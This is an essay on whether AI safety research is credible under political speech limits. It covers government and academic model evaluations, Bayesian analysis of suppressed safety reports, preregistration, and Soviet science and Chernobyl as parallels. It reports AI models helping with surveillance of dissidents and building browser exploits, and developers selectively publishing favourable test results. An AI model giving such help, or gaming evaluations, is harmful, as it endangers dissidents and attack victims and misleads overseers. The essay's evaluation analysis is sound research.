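# Can AI safety research be credible where political speech is limited?

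## The question and its terms

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems can cause serious harm and how people can prevent it. Researchers do this work at universities, AI companies, non-profit groups and government institutes. Much of what they publish consists of safety claims, statements that an AI system does or does not have a dangerous ability, tendency or flaw. Companies use these claims to decide whether to release a model, and governments use them to decide whether to buy or regulate one. Governments also limit what researchers may study and publish, sometimes because a subject is politically sensitive. Where they do, readers must work out which safety claims they can still believe.

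Most safety claims rest on an evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Political limits affect some evaluations more than others, as two from 2026 illustrate. One examined AI models' help with weapons and cyber-attacks, and the other examined their help with surveillance, including of dissidents.

The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre ran the weapons test. It was then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and had been renamed CAISSI by November 2026. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), staff asked a model from the Chinese company Z.ai sensitive biology questions and counted how often it answered. It answered more often, and in more detail, than the American models tested. Staff also sent it 30 plainly malicious requests for help with cyber-attacks. GLM-5.2 refused most of those, but it never refused on ten tasks that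 involved building working attacks on known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine.

The surveillance test, *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026), came from a Canadian university. Hussain put 55 plainly worded surveillance requests to ChatGPT's public website and got substantive guidance on 33 of them. When asked about a government tool for suppressing protest, ChatGPT declined to give instructions for profiling dissidents, then described how such a system would combine camera footage, phone metadata and social media activity to identify organisers. Hussain chose the requests to show a range of outputs, so the result is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general.

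Many bodies could publish the weapons test. The American centre is housed at the standards agency NIST, and its web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives its focus as "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Britain's AI Security Institute has a similar list. A Chinese company could probably publish one too, since the large Chinese developers have signed a public pledge on testing models for safety.

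Fewer institutions could run the surveillance test. An academic in Canada, Britain or the United States can publish it, but the American centre's remit does not mention police or state misuse, and no public body there has an obvious duty to run it. In China, a researcher who showed that a model helps police find dissidents would presumably run a risk that a colleague testing for weapons would not. Sample safety questions written to accompany China's AI standards treat advocacy for human rights as a possible threat to state power, according to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and information control.

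### Accuracy, completeness and checkability

People who call research credible may mean that what it reports is accurate, that it leaves out nothing important, or that outsiders can check it. A safety claim can have any one of these properties without the others.

The GLM-5.2 assessment does well on accuracy. CAISI ran the model on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to rule out errors in its set-up. The assessment is only partly checkable. GLM-5.2 has open weights, so anyone can download the model's parameters and test it independently. Some of the tests are also public, but CAISI keeps its biology questions and malicious cyber requests private, so outsiders cannot repeat those parts of the assessment exactly. There are ordinary reasons for keeping test questions private, such as keeping them out of a model's training data, but doing so still limits what readers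 can check.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is incomplete. It covers general capabilities, cyber capabilities, the security of the model when it acts as an agent, and safeguards against misuse. It has no section on political censorship, which CAISI had measured in an earlier evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking. That model's answers matched about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing such results, although the administration had told it in the AI Action Plan to study the matter and publish "as appropriate". Even if every number about GLM-5.2 is right, a ministry or newspaper choosing a model could not learn from them whether it hides political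 facts. The assessment states its scope at the start, but only a reader who knew the earlier work would notice that a topic had been dropped.

No report covers everything, so an omission counts against completeness when the missing finding could change what a sensible reader does. It matters less when someone else supplies the finding. For instance, Alex Colville of the China Media Project asked an earlier GLM model about Uyghur cultural exchange programmes and got a template answer about the government's work to preserve traditional culture. The American centre's silence on censorship would do more damage if outsiders could not run such tests.

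### Kinds of limit

A limit on political speech is a rule or threat that discourages people from studying or saying something because of its political content. These limits differ in who imposes them and when in the research they take effect.

Content law governs what people may say and what an AI system may produce. China's AI standards, for example, place violations of "core socialist values" at the top of a list of 31 risks that developers must guard against. Such a law can change what "safe" means, so that a model passes a safety test partly by avoiding political subjects.

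Publication review applies after the work is finished, when an authority must approve it before release. In June 2026, Senator Ted Budd raised a possible case in a letter citing reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (the most capable models at a given time). His office published the letter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

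State oversight means government power over a research body's agenda, staff, money or reporting line, and it takes effect before the research produces any findings. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The minister told Parliament that the department deals with those issues elsewhere (Parallel Parliament, 2025). That may be a sensible division of labour. Every public laboratory is subject to some oversight, which limits political speech only when officials use it to exclude a question from the agenda because of its politics. Outsiders cannot easily tell a division of labour from a political exclusion, because if an institute never runs a test, there is no suppressed result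 to leak.

Funding conditions are terms that come with money, such as a grant that excludes certain topics. Political pressure on funders can have much the same effect without a written term. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described the case of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university programme that studied disinformation, in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026). A House subcommittee subpoenaed the observatory on the theory that its research was censorship. Under pressure from that inquiry, private lawsuits and broad demands for documents, the observatory lost its funding and leadership and wound down.

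The same case concerned visa and travel rules. In May 2025 the US State Department announced that it would restrict visas for foreigners it held responsible for censoring Americans. By December, it had sent a cable instructing consular officers to search the histories of applicants for skilled-worker visas for work in fact-checking, content moderation and "trust and safety", the industry's name for protecting users from abuse. On 14 July 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the policy while the case continues, finding that it probably burdened speech because of the viewpoint expressed. The Knight Institute, one of the two organisations that brought the suit, lists a request to clarify the order as still undecided on its case page, *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*.

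Self-censorship is dropping or softening a question or finding for fear of consequences, without being ordered to. In the visa case, the coalition, which has about 500 members in 47 countries, reported that some noncitizen members had narrowed their research, declined to speak in public or stayed away from conferences. Members with US citizenship were also affected, because their collaborators withdrew from shared work. These accounts come from the side that sued, and the court relied on them only for a preliminary ruling, but they fit other evidence. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) cites a study of Wikipedia traffic in June 2013, when Americans learned how widely the National Security Agency (NSA) was monitoring the internet. Visits to articles on privacy-sensitive topics fell at once, although the penalties for reading them had not changed. The same paper cites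 evidence that personal legal threats and the certainty of surveillance produce more self-censorship than statutes do, so a country's laws are a poor guide to how much its researchers hold back.

### Restrictions with another purpose

Researchers also work under restrictions that have nothing to do with political opinion. Security classification keeps information secret because an enemy could use it. An executive order of 2 June 2026, for example, set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. According to the Office of Senator Ted Budd, the order let the director of the NSA decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Commercial secrecy protects a company's products. OpenAI no longer discloses on its public website which version of ChatGPT is answering, so nobody can be sure of repeating Hussain's test on the same model. Export controls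 stop certain technology from reaching certain countries. People who find a software flaw commonly tell the maker first and publish once a fix exists. In peer review, other scientists judge a paper's quality, and an author rejected by one journal can try another.

Any of these restrictions can leave a safety claim incomplete or uncheckable, and readers should give the claim less weight accordingly. Unlike limits on political speech, they are triggered by danger, ownership, destination, timing or quality. A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the work would have been restricted in the same way if the government had welcomed its political message.

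That test does not always give a clear answer. In late 2025 the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, asked the AI company Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its model Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. One of its reasons was a safety claim about its own product. Based on Claude's training and testing, the company did not believe the model was safe for those uses. It also made this argument publicly. In February and March 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk" to national security.

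Two courts then reached different conclusions about the government's motives. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining reason was a lack of "trust", which officials tied to the company's hostility in the press. The judge also noted that, days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

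On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the department's exclusion of Claude under a different statute. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) found "ample support" for a security reason. Restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested, and a dispute over its use in an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether it would perform as needed. On the free-speech claim, the majority held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation. One of the three judges dissented. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

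Because the statutes differ, neither ruling simply cancels the other. A supplier's refusal to support certain uses can be a real problem for an army, and officials can also want to punish a critic. Whatever the motive, the government's actions may affect other researchers. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that these actions threatened to chill "professional debate" about AI's risks. Someone deciding whether to publish an unwelcome finding about a model has to weigh that threat without knowing which court judged the motive correctly.

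### The sceptic's argument

A sceptic can turn these worries into a short argument:

1. Safety research is credible only if researchers can study, publish and check bad news about any serious risk.
2. Limits on political speech prevent this for some serious risks.
3. Therefore safety research under such limits is not credible.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The word "any" in the first premise is the most open to challenge. That premise is based on the idea that people consult safety research to find out what could go wrong. If researchers may report only some dangers, their work as a whole will look more reassuring than the facts justify, even when each paper is sound.

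The second premise requires at least one serious risk that falls under the limits on political speech. The usual candidate is misuse by the state, meaning a government's use of AI for unlawful or abusive surveillance, censorship, repression, propaganda or seizure of power. Colville makes a similar argument about China. Several Western observers think Chinese and Western views of safety are converging. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us", and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace read the Chinese companies' pledge as a surprising consensus on safeguards. Colville replies that ten of the pledge's 17 signatories also contributed to the standards that put political security first. On this view, state control of information is itself a catastrophic risk, and the Chinese definition of safety treats that control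 as part of safety.

But neither premise is specific to China. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) cites the international market in surveillance technology as evidence that authoritarian practices also occur outside historically authoritarian regimes. If online disinformation counts as a serious risk, the American visa policy satisfied the second premise for noncitizens who studied it. A sceptic who dismisses Chinese research on these grounds must also dismiss some American research, or else argue that the limits differ in degree, which the argument does not currently take into account.

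One objection is that credibility belongs to individual claims rather than to countries. Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2 and test whether it answers dangerous biology questions. If a laboratory in Beijing reported that it did, the laboratory's silence about police surveillance would not make the report false. On this view, which denies the first premise, a claim can be judged on its own evidence even if its authors cannot speak freely about other subjects. The sceptic can answer that outsiders can check only published findings, and that the worry was about findings that go unpublished.

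Another objection is that researchers can separate technical questions from political ones. A government that punishes research on dissent may still want the truth about biological weapons, since an epidemic would threaten it too. If so, the limits in the second premise damage research on political subjects but leave technical work intact. The sceptic doubts that the two are so easy to separate. One of Hussain's requests to ChatGPT was for a system that recognises faces across 500 cameras at once. ChatGPT treated this as an engineering problem and gave a full list of hardware and software. The same answer would help a police force that wanted to know who had attended a demonstration.

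## What a safety report is worth when some findings cannot be published

How much a missing finding should worry readers depends on why it is missing. A censor may have withheld it, altered it, replaced it with a more favorable one, or prevented anyone from looking for it. Readers can quantify each case with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

Under this rule, a reader starts with a prior, the probability they gave the claim before seeing the evidence. They then estimate how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false, and multiply the prior odds by that ratio.

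Suppose that 30% of AI models are dangerous, and that a test flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. Among 1,000 models, the test flags 240 of the 300 dangerous ones and 70 of the 700 safe ones. It passes the other 60 dangerous models and 630 safe ones. If the testers publish everything, readers see 310 reports with a flag and 690 clean reports. A clean report therefore lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 30% to 60/690, or about 9%, and a flag raises it to 240/310, or about 77%.

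These figures are invented, and a different prior would give different percentages. The example also assumes that readers know the test's error rates and that the censor reacts to test results without knowing anything else about the models.

### Withholding, rewriting, selecting and omitting

Suppose first that the censor withholds 90% of the flags and lets every clean report through. Of the 310 flags, 279 disappear, and 216 of those concern dangerous models. All 690 clean reports are still published, so a model with a clean report still has a 9% chance of being dangerous. But if readers know that someone tested a model and no report came out, they can infer that it is one of the 279. Its chance of being dangerous is then 216/279, or 77%, the same as for a model with a published flag.

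A missing report is weaker evidence of danger when readers cannot tell whether anyone tested the model. Suppose testers examine 1,000 of 2,000 models, chosen without regard to danger. Of the 1,000 untested models, 300 are dangerous. Another 279 models were tested and flagged, but the flags were withheld, and 216 of these are dangerous. A model with no report therefore has a 516/1,279 chance of being dangerous, or about 40%.

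Rewriting does more damage to clean reports. If the censor turns 90% of the flags into clean reports, there are 969 clean reports, of which 690 are genuine and 279 false. They cover 276 dangerous models (60 that the test missed and 216 that it caught), so a model with a clean report has a 276/969, or about 28%, chance of being dangerous. A reader who started at 30% has learned almost nothing, and no reports are missing that might make the reader suspicious.

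Readers who see only the published reports would struggle to tell withholding from rewriting, because almost all the reports look clean either way. Under withholding, 31 of the 721 published reports are flags, compared with 31 of 1,000 under rewriting. But the figure for a clean report is 9% under withholding and 28% under rewriting. Readers need to know how many tests took place to find out which case they are in.

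Selecting means running several tests and showing a favourable one. Suppose a developer runs five tests and publishes one clean result if it has any. A dangerous model fails all five with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so 67% of dangerous models produce at least one clean result, as do nearly all safe models. Out of 1,000 models, about 202 dangerous and 700 safe ones get a clean report, so a model with a clean report has about a 22% chance (202/902) of being dangerous. A reader who thought the developer had run only one test would wrongly put that chance at 9%.

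The 22% figure assumes that the tests err independently, which may not be true if one team designed all five. It also assumes that the report had room for only one result. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analysed a similar case, in which a salesman can show a buyer only some of his data, and found that the salesman shows the most favourable items and the buyer allows for this. If the developer could have published all five results and chose to publish one, readers should suspect that the other four were flags. Four flags and one clean result would put the probability of danger at 99.7%.

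Omitting a question means that nobody studies it. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being dangerous in each of two unrelated ways: it could help someone make biological weapons, or it could help police track dissidents. A clean report on biological weapons lowers the first chance to 9% but leaves the second at 30%. This matters when someone calls the model safe overall, because the report lowers the chance of at least one danger from 51% to 36%, and even a perfect biology test could not bring it below 30%.

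### Registering tests in advance

Drug research offers a well-documented case in which unfavourable findings were both withheld and rewritten. De Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018), in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, traced 105 antidepressant trials through the files of the FDA, the US medicines regulator. The FDA had judged 53 of them positive and 52 negative or questionable. Journals published 52 of the positive trials but only 25 of the others. Ten of those 25 appeared as positive because the articles left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome for a secondary one. A doctor who relied on the journals would have found 62 apparently positive trials out of 77, although the FDA had judged only about half of all the trials positive.

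De Vries and colleagues could count the missing trials because companies must register in advance any trial they intend to use to get a drug approved. Registration may also have encouraged publication, since all 25 trials that finished in 2004 or later were published, including nine negative ones. Medical journal editors began to require registration in 2005 and the FDA extended its own rules in 2007, although only 14 of the 25 trials were legally bound to register. But only about half of the trials on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov were published within two years of finishing, and de Vries and colleagues think independent researchers may have to inspect registries closely before registration deters anyone from leaving trials unpublished.

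The clearest example of selective publication in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the same site, and the leaderboard measures popularity with users, not safety. But the statistical problem is the same as in the five-test example, because a score picked for being the highest is partly due to luck. Singh and colleagues proposed that the site publish every score, with no option to retract.

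*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls registration of tests "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation", and according to *Reproducibility* (2025), AI journals and conferences do not require it. In *Evaluation Cards* (2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues built a database of 635 benchmarks, or standard tests. It had no links to registered plans for any of them, though plans filed elsewhere might not appear there. They also found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark. Readers who want to check a report for rewriting therefore usually have no second report to compare it with.

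Researchers can, however, file a plan before they collect data. On 25 March 2026, researchers filed the protocol for *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), along with a rule for choosing which future models to test. They then applied the protocol to six models that companies released afterwards. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a general procedure in which evaluators file a time-stamped plan before collecting data and later explain any departures from it.

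What a plan must contain depends on the kind of suppression. The date and subject of each test are enough to expose withholding. To expose selective reporting, the register must also list every test. Rewriting is harder to catch because the public report may look complete. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, recommends that the plan state beforehand what would count as a bad result, which helps. The standard accepts a plan lodged privately with a credible third party, which could suit a government that does not want to reveal its test questions. Someone still has to compare the plan with the real results, or repeat the test.

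A register does not prevent omission, since it contains only the tests that someone decided to run. It could even make omission more attractive. Firms sometimes avoid collecting data on their products so that nobody can later ask for it. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) notes this motive in earlier economic theory. An official who expects an embarrassing answer has the same reason not to commission a study. The remedy for omission is to have other researchers who are free to ask the question and have the funding to study it.

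### When silence counts as bad news

Under some conditions, readers can infer what a report withholds even without a register. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains why, using the example of a seller of boxed apples. Each box holds between zero and 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller knows how many. The seller may say as little as he likes but may not lie. A seller with a full box will say so. Buyers then know that an unlabelled box holds at most 99 apples, so a seller with 99 does better by labelling his box too. The same reasoning applies to 98, and so on down. In the end, buyers assume that an unlabelled box is empty, and sellers have no reason to hide the number. Economists call this result unravelling.

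Milgrom proved a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal but not falsify them. Buyers assume the worst about whatever is missing, so his best strategy is to disclose everything. If the same logic held for AI, developers with clean results would publish them, readers would treat every silent developer as having failed, and withholding results would achieve nothing.

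The argument depends on demanding conditions. Whoever reports the findings must not lie, and rewriting them breaks that rule. Buyers must be able to tell when something is missing, and Milgrom acknowledged that in his model they can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." The silent party must also suffer when readers assume the worst. A company might lose sales, but a ministry that tests other people's models may lose little.

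Readers must also be suspicious enough of what a report leaves out, and often they are not. Jin and colleagues had 324 people play a game in which a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it. Senders earned more when the receiver guessed high, and receivers earned more when they guessed accurately. In theory, everyone with a number above 1 should reveal it. About 95% of senders with a 4 or 5 did, but most senders with a 2 withheld it and earned more by doing so, because receivers guessed too high when no number was revealed. Over 45 rounds, players came to behave as the theory predicts only when they learned the true number after every round. People who read safety reports seldom get that feedback. An agency that buys a model with no published test results, for example, may never find out what the tests showed.

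### Silence with an innocent explanation

Unravelling also fails when the silent party might have nothing to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would not hurt the firm's future earnings if released. One answer is that outsiders cannot tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, showed that this uncertainty leads managers to disclose good news and withhold bad news.

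It takes surprisingly little uncertainty to protect a lot of bad news. Suppose in the apple example that every number up to 100 is equally likely, and that there is a chance q that the seller has not counted his apples and cannot prove it. Buyers will value an unlabelled box at the average content of all unlabelled boxes, τ. A seller who has counted fewer than τ apples keeps quiet and passes for someone who has not counted. The value of τ then has to satisfy

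q × (50 − τ) = (1 − q) × τ² / 200

This is the apple version of an equation from Jung and Kwon, which *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) restates. The left side is the upward pull of the uncounted boxes, which hold 50 apples on average, and the right side is the downward pull of the boxes whose sellers are hiding a low count. If half of the sellers have not counted, τ is about 41, so every seller who has counted fewer than 41 apples stays silent. If only one in ten has not counted, τ is 24. Even if only one in a hundred has not counted, sellers with fewer than nine apples can still hide their count.

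*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes, in a review of earlier work, that the same problem arises when readers do not know how much evidence exists. For example, a developer can publish five test results but cannot easily prove that there was no sixth.

A government that cites national security has an especially durable excuse for withholding findings. Bertomeu and colleagues show that Dye's kind of uncertainty is equivalent to a cost of disclosure that is sometimes zero and sometimes infinite, and that only the silent party can observe. Secrecy about AI tests fits this description. No responsible official would publish findings that would help an attacker, but other findings would only embarrass someone. If officials give the same reason for withholding both kinds, outsiders cannot tell them apart, so officials can pass off embarrassing findings as dangerous ones.

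Genuine secrets make it harder for readers to infer danger from a missing result. Suppose readers know that testers examined all of the same 1,000 models. Genuine security reasons keep a fifth of the results secret, whether or not the model was flagged, and the censor withholds 90% of the remaining flags. The genuine secrets cover 200 models, 60 of them dangerous, and the censor hides another 223, of which 173 are dangerous. A model with no published result then has a 55% chance of being dangerous (233 of 423), compared with 77% if there were no genuine secrets. If genuine security reasons cover half of the results, the chance falls to 40%, the same as when half of the models went untested.

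This discount applies only if the security rule covers clean results as well as flags. That is often doubtful, because a finding that a model can help to build a weapon is itself sensitive, while a finding that it cannot is much easier to publish. If officials classify only flags, silence after a known test puts the chance at 77%, even when every official is acting in good faith. A blanket order to stop publishing, such as the one the American testing centre reportedly received, hides clean results and flags alike, so silence about a particular model leaves the chance at 30%.

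Governments could keep real secrets and still make their silence easier to interpret by announcing in advance which kinds of result they will classify and by publishing test dates. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses outside evaluators working within AI companies, describes a similar contract. The developer may block publication of the findings but must still disclose the purpose and dates of the review. In the worked example, knowing that a test took place raises the probability that silence means a bad result from 40% to 77%, so a developer with a clean result would have a strong reason to allow its publication.

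A body's past record also helps, up to a point. *The Kind of Silence* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2022) models firms that can either report everything or report only good news. In the model, investors think better of a silent firm if it has a reputation for candour, because they think it less likely to be hiding something. But a candid firm may find it profitable to stop being candid, so investors must also consider its current incentives. A testing institute that published embarrassing results under one minister may not do so under the next. Outsiders occasionally get direct evidence of withholding. Jung and Kwon point out that when investors learn bad news independently and managers respond with information showing that things are less bad than feared, the managers reveal that they had been withholding that information.

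### When readers do not know the suppression rate

Most of these calculations assumed that the censor suppresses 90% of flags. In practice readers rarely know the rate, which may make the arithmetic less useful, but some of the results do not depend on it. For the same worked example, the table gives the chance that a model is dangerous at different suppression rates.

| Share of flags suppressed | Clean report, flags withheld | Silence after a known test, flags withheld | Silence when half of models are tested, flags withheld | Clean report, flags rewritten |
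|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | no silence | 30% | 9% |
| 10% | 9% | 77% | 31% | 12% |
| 50% | 9% | 77% | 36% | 21% |
| 90% | 9% | 77% | 40% | 28% |
| 100% | 9% | 77% | 41% | 30% |

If readers are confident that the censor only withholds findings, they can take clean reports at face value without knowing how often it does so, and treat silence after a known test as a flag. Even when they don't know whether a test took place, silence is never evidence that a model is safe. When a government publishes nothing about a model, finding out whether officials tested it is more useful than estimating how much they suppress. If the censor withholds 90% of flags, silence implies a 31% chance that a model is unsafe when testers examine a tenth of all models, and a 64% chance when they examine nine-tenths.

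A published flag keeps its value of 77% throughout, because neither withholding nor rewriting creates false flags. Bad news is therefore especially credible when it comes from a body that would have preferred good news. But a government may welcome bad news about a foreign rival's model, and in that case its flags deserve suspicion while its clean reports deserve trust.

Clean reports are much harder to use if they may have been rewritten. A reader who doesn't know how often this happens can say only that the chance that a model is dangerous is between 9% and 30%. Publishing only the best of several results leaves a similar range. The chance of danger after one clean result is 13% if it is the better of two and 28% if it is the best of ten. The chance could rise above 30% if officials know more than the tests reveal and issue clean reports mainly to protect models they know to be dangerous.

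Checking even a few reports narrows the range considerably. When the censor rewrites 90% of flags, 279 of the 969 clean reports are false. Suppose outsiders picked ten clean reports at random and repeated the tests, and a repeated test always gave the same result as the original test. All ten reports would hold up only about 3% of the time, so if they did, that would be good evidence against rewriting on that scale. Outsiders can repeat the tests on open-weight models if they have the test questions, but for closed models they need permission from the developer or a government.

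## Whether technical work can be kept apart from politics: evidence from other sciences

Governments limited what scientists could study long before AI existed, and outsiders have since checked many of the results. This history lets us test whether a state can forbid political questions and still get sound answers to technical ones. The Soviet Union alone provides evidence on both sides. Its physicists were among the best in the world, but a false theory displaced genetics there.

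### Physics and genetics in the Soviet Union

Soviet physicists worked for a government that killed some of their colleagues. The secret police shot the theorist Matvei Bronstein in 1938 and imprisoned Lev Landau, a future Nobel laureate, for a year. Between 1928 and 1932, party activists also drove out the older leaders of Soviet mathematics. Yet seven Soviet physicists won Nobel Prizes between 1958 and 1978, and mathematicians everywhere still use the foundations for probability that Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933.

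Part of the explanation is that the state needed the results. It funded physics and mathematics because it wanted bombs, rockets and industry, and it raised scientists' salaries several-fold after the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan. Early in 1949, officials cancelled a planned conference that would have condemned relativity and quantum mechanics as philosophically unsound. In the usual account, which rests on later recollections, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the bomb project, had warned that there could be no bomb without those theories. His team tested one that August. Officials also could not decree the answers in physics, because a failed bomb test could reveal their errors. Mathematics is even easier to check, because a mathematician in any country can go through a proof.

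Scientists' standing also gave them some protection. *Science as Co-Producer of Soviet Polity* (2020) traces the authority of Soviet intellectuals partly to their command of scientific knowledge, which had a reputation for unmatched truth and objectivity. The physicist Pyotr Kapitza used his standing to help get Landau released, but nobody saved Bronstein.

Repression may even have pushed talented people into physics. *Why Russians Excel in Math and Physics*, a 2012 opinion article in The Moscow Times, argues that ambitious people chose these subjects because business, politics and much of cultural life were closed to them. If so, the success of Soviet physics is a poor guide to how science in general fares under repression. *Freedom and physics*, in Physics Today, concludes from the Soviet and Chinese examples that physics can flourish without political freedom, but that where connections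 matter more than merit, it achieves less than it could. Nobody can measure that loss, because it consists of work that people like Bronstein never got to do.

Soviet genetics, by contrast, was not kept apart from politics. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko held that plants pass on traits they acquire during their lives, and he claimed to have turned a winter wheat into a spring wheat. According to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Lysenkoism in Biology*, the claim had little scientific merit but appealed to Stalin and other leaders desperate for more food. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, lost his post as head of the agricultural academy in 1935. The police arrested him in 1940, and he died in prison.

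Genetics survived Vavilov's arrest, and for a time it seemed to be recovering. In 1947 the main Soviet philosophical journal published an article critical of Lysenko, and biologists repeated the criticisms at conferences. Then, in August 1948, Stalin personally directed a session of the agricultural academy at which Lysenko's side won outright. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Party Control of Science-Genetics* describes the resolution that the Academy of Sciences passed on 26 August. The resolution removed senior biologists from their posts, closed genetics laboratories, and ordered new research plans and new editorial boards for journals. Soviet genetics began to recover only after Nikita Khrushchev, who had also backed Lysenko, fell from power in 1964. By then Soviet agriculture and molecular biology had suffered, and a generation of students had missed the training their teachers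 would have given them.

State need and checkable results cannot fully explain why physics fared better than genetics, because the Soviet government needed grain as well as bombs, and anyone can test a claim about wheat by planting it. But Lysenko's claims took longer to test, and failures were easier to explain away, because a harvest takes a season and also depends on weather, seed and labour. By August 1948 Stalin had also endorsed Lysenko's position, so a geneticist who reported a failed trial was contradicting Stalin.

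The wartime alliance with Britain and the United States had helped Soviet geneticists, who had close ties to Western science, and the start of the Cold War hurt them. So the content of genetics did not determine when it became political, either. Kojevnikov (1999), a historian of Soviet science, points out that every society has to decide which questions are for scientists and which are for politicians, and that important cases often have no agreed answer. Even when a government promises to leave technical questions alone, it usually keeps the power to decide which questions are technical.

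### The control rods at Chernobyl

The ministry that ran the Soviet bomb programme also oversaw the design of the RBMK, the type of power reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. Soviet engineers had found a serious fault in the reactor's emergency shutdown system more than two years earlier. No ideology was at stake, and the government had good reason to want safe reactors.

The fault was in the control rods, which slow the nuclear reaction by absorbing neutrons. Most had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When an operator pulled a rod all the way out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. When the rod started back down, the graphite pushed that water out of the channel. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction at the bottom of the core briefly sped up. Lowering many rods at once to stop the reactor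 could therefore increase its power at first. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

INSAG-7, published as the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), is the most detailed public account of who knew about this. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental body that promotes and inspects civil nuclear power, and INSAG is its panel of safety advisers. The report includes the findings of a Soviet commission chaired by Nikolai Shteynberg.

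The commission traced the warnings back to an accident that released radioactivity at the first RBMK unit, near Leningrad, on 30 November 1975. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel. But experts whom the ministry convened the following May understood that the reactor's design was responsible, and one leading institute wanted a faster emergency shutdown system. The people who ran RBMK plants did not learn the real causes.

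The operators did get a new rule requiring them to shut the reactor down if the control rods left in the core amounted to fewer than 15. Anatoly Dyatlov, a deputy chief engineer at Chernobyl, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that staff there thought the rule was meant to keep power evenly spread through the core. Dyatlov had reason to blame the designers, since he supervised the test that ended in the explosion. But INSAG also found that the operators, who broke the limit on the night of the accident, did not know why it mattered for safety.

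Engineers measured the rod effect in late 1983, while starting up new reactors at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl. This time the chief designer told the other RBMK plants about the effect and promised design changes, but never made them. He also proposed limiting how many rods operators could withdraw completely, but nobody imposed the limit. According to the IAEA's advisers, many people apparently believed that the conditions in which the effect would matter could never occur.

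In August 1986, Soviet scientists explained the Chernobyl accident to foreign experts at an IAEA meeting in Vienna. They put most of the blame on the operators. They acknowledged one design flaw, the reactor's tendency to gain power as its cooling water turned to steam, as the Los Angeles Times reported at the time in *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*. They did not mention the control rods, although by mid-June the designers had announced the first repairs, which included keeping the rods 1.2 metres inside the core. INSAG, the IAEA's nuclear safety advisory group, found the Soviet explanation plausible and based its first report on it.

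The Soviet team had also handed over data on rod positions and power distribution just before the explosion. Some analysts who ran these data through their models found that steam alone could not easily explain the power surge, so they looked for another mechanism. The rod effect apparently first became public in Western analyses, and Soviet experts acknowledged it at a conference in 1987.

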